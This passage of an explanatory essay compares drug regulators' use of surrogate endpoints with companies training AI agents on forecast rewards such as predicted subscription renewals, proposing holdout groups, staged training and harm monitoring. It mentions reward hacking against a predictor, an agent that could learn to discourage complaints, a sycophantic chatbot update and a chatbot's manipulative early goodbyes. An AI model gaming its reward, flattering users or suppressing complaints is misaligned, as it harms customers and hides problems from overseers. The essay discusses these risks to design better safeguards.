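Median progression-free survival was 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.66), according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Receives BLA for Ivonescimab Combo in Advanced Metastatic EGFR NSCLC*. Median overall survival was 16.8 months with the drug and 14.0 months without it (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01). The P value for overall survival was 0.057, and the trial's plan required a value below 0.0448. The FDA refused the drug in November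 2026.

The survival result is much better than those for idelalisib or venetoclax. Its confidence interval makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, and the best estimate is a benefit. But BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety* reports that the FDA considered the gain in progression-free survival modest given the added risks. The agency also could not tell whether the result applied to American patients, because 93% of the events that counted towards progression-free survival had occurred in patients enrolled in China. It had raised this doubt about comparability in 2023, and again in 2025 before the company applied.

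Summit Therapeutics pointed to longer follow-up of its Western patients, among whom the hazard ratio for death had improved from 0.98 to 0.76. According to an opinion piece in BioSpace, the confidence interval for these 165 patients ran from 0.52 to 1.10, and the worldwide figure combined new Western data with older Asian data. The FDA treated the analysis as exploratory and advised a new trial. Summit replied that no approved treatment has shown a significant survival benefit in these patients.

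The FDA doesn't apply a fixed threshold. Two months earlier it had accepted a 6.8-month gain in progression-free survival for the accelerated approval of camizestrant, compared with a gain of 2.4 months for ivonescimab.

### Keeping a randomized group outside the optimization

The subscription company could create the equivalent of a placebo group by keeping a random 5% of customers on the agent it used before it began training on the forecast, then comparing the two groups' renewal rates a year later. This is easier than in medicine, because the company can randomize customers automatically and those in the comparison group still get a working service.

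To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 76% to 75%, the company would need about 29,000 customers in each group. If its forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test on the forecast alone would need only about 1,600 in each. The forecast looks more precise than it is because it varies less than the outcome, which is either renewal or not. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow confidence intervals around such forecasts leave out the error from hidden causes.

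The company also has to maintain an old model for a year and withhold any real improvements from those customers. If it keeps updating the main agent, the comparison measures the combined effect of a year of changes, so it can't identify which changes caused the harm.

### Comparing policies on the real outcome

A company that tests several policies can treat each one as a trial. For each policy, it records the forecast change in renewals and, a year later, the actual change. It can then calculate a trial-level R² and a surrogate threshold effect for its predictor. It can release a new policy only if the forecast gain exceeds that threshold.

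Technology firms have a large advantage over medicine here, because platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. But few of these last for months, and teams usually end an experiment early if it has a very large effect in either direction, so the long experiments are a biased sample and provide little evidence about harmful policies. To find out where its forecast fails, a company would have to keep running some policies it already suspects are bad, which would harm some customers. It should also test policies trained hard to score well on the predictor, which Meta left out when it checked its predictor of hearts on ten versions of its chatbot.

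### Revalidating after the policy shifts

The confirmatory trial is the hardest of medicine's checks to transfer to predicted rewards. A drug is still the same molecule after a five-year trial, but if a company updates its agent every month, a one-year result comes from a version that is twelve updates old. Faster experiments can't fix this, because the delay comes from waiting for customers to decide whether to renew.

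The company can reduce the problem by refitting the predictor on conversations with recent versions as their outcomes arrive. It can also use earlier events, such as cancellations in the first month, as an intermediate check, although these are surrogates too. Following the matching idea from Hartog and colleagues, it can check whether any policy with a known outcome behaved like the new one. If none did, the company should treat the forecast like LDL for a new class of drug. This caution would delay the policies that training has changed most, which may include the most valuable ones.

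### Limiting training until outcomes arrive

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward usually rose before it fell. A company could train its agent a short distance from the original policy, release it to some customers, and train further only when their renewals confirm the gain. As in the 2022 law, it could also require the outcome experiment to be under way before the wider release.

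If a company waits for the outcome before each new round of training, a one-year outcome allows one round a year. Kuaishou's seven-day outcome would allow about fifty. A company that waits a year gives up whatever the additional rounds would have gained, and its competitors may not wait. It also has no regulator to hold it to the schedule. Drug companies do have one, and they still let a third of their unfinished trials run late.

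A policy is easier to withdraw than a drug. OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic update within three days of the release reaching users, whereas idelalisib kept its lymphoma approvals for nearly six years after its failed trials. Quick withdrawal can make a limited release acceptable without a year of data if the harm shows up quickly, but it doesn't bring back customers who have left or undo the effects of bad advice that people have followed.

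### Watching for harms that the predictor omits

CAST's safety board counted deaths from any cause, which is how it caught an effect that nobody had predicted. This measure is useful because almost every serious harm eventually adds to it.

The subscription company has nothing as comprehensive. Even renewal falls short, because some customers renew only because they forgot to cancel. The company would have to list possible harms, such as refunds that never arrived, repeat complaints and false statements, and look for each one. It can do this cheaply and within weeks, since it already has most of the records. But the list would miss harms that nobody has thought of. Meta's researchers noticed the early goodbyes only after they read what the chatbot was writing, so it is also worth reading a random sample of conversations.

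The measures should stay out of the reward. If the company trains the agent to lower its complaint count, the agent may learn to discourage complaints, and the count will no longer be an independent check. A company could also set a limit for harm in advance, as CAST's safety board did, but its managers would have to obey it even if the forecast was still rising.

### The case against waiting

Every check that relies on the real outcome delays a treatment that may work, and people with a fatal disease and no alternative may reasonably accept a drug on weaker evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. The average includes drugs that did not help, and the estimate comes from a model rather than a randomized comparison. Even so, more people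 would have died if every drug had been held back until there was survival data, including HIV patients in 1996.

This argument is much weaker for the subscription company. Its customers already have an agent that works, and a year's delay costs the company money. The argument would be stronger for an AI system that gave medical advice to people who couldn't see a doctor.

A better argument for predicted rewards is that some outcomes arrive too late to guide training. If the subscription company doesn't use a forecast, it will still have to train on something, probably a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation. That is also a surrogate, and in the simulated shop immediate ratings were a much worse reward than ratings given after a simulated outcome.

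The Netflix result also suggests that waiting on every small change would be wasteful, since 95% of early decisions matched the later ones. But people designed most of those changes, and the comparison stopped at two months. The result supports quick decisions about modest, familiar changes. It is much weaker evidence about a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise a forecast, and for that policy a year of real renewal data would be far more useful.
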